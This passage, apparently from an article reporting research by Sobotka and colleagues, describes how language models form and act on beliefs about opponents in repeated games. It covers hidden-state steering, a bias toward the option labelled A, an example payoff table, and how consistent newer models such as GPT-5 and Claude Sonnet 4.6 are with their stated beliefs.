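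Sobotka and colleagues then altered the hidden states to make a model represent a different opponent strategy. In the repeated games, this moved the model's play in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the beliefs into the prompt had a much larger effect on actions but did not reliably improve the scores.

Good play was also poor evidence of accurate beliefs. In a related test, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time when opponent types differed in their payoffs, even though its hidden states revealed least about the opponent's type in that version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded directly to past moves without working out the opponent's type.

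Llama favoured whichever action was labelled A, even when Sobotka and colleagues changed the order of the options, so some of the choices reflected the label rather than a belief or preference about the opponent. One of their example games shows how hard it can be to interpret a single move.

| Model's action | Model gets, if the opponent plays A or B | Opponent gets, if it plays A or B |
|---|---|---|
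| A | 4.2 or 4.4 | 6.5 or 8.9 |
| B | 9.6 or 7.9 | 3.8 or 5.3 |

B gives the model more points whatever the opponent does, so a model that maximised only its own points in that round would choose B whatever move it predicted. A model that chose A might have a bias towards the letter, or its choice might reflect concern for the opponent. Swapping the labels would test the first explanation. Changing only the opponent's points would help to test the second, because the opponent's strategy would stay the same. Sobotka and colleagues checked whether training models to follow instructions explained their results on beliefs, but that check did not cover whether concern for the opponent lowered the models' scores.

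Newer models' choices were more consistent with their stated beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini could have improved its expected score by best-responding to its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, gave more accurate beliefs in almost every test and showed little bias towards either letter.
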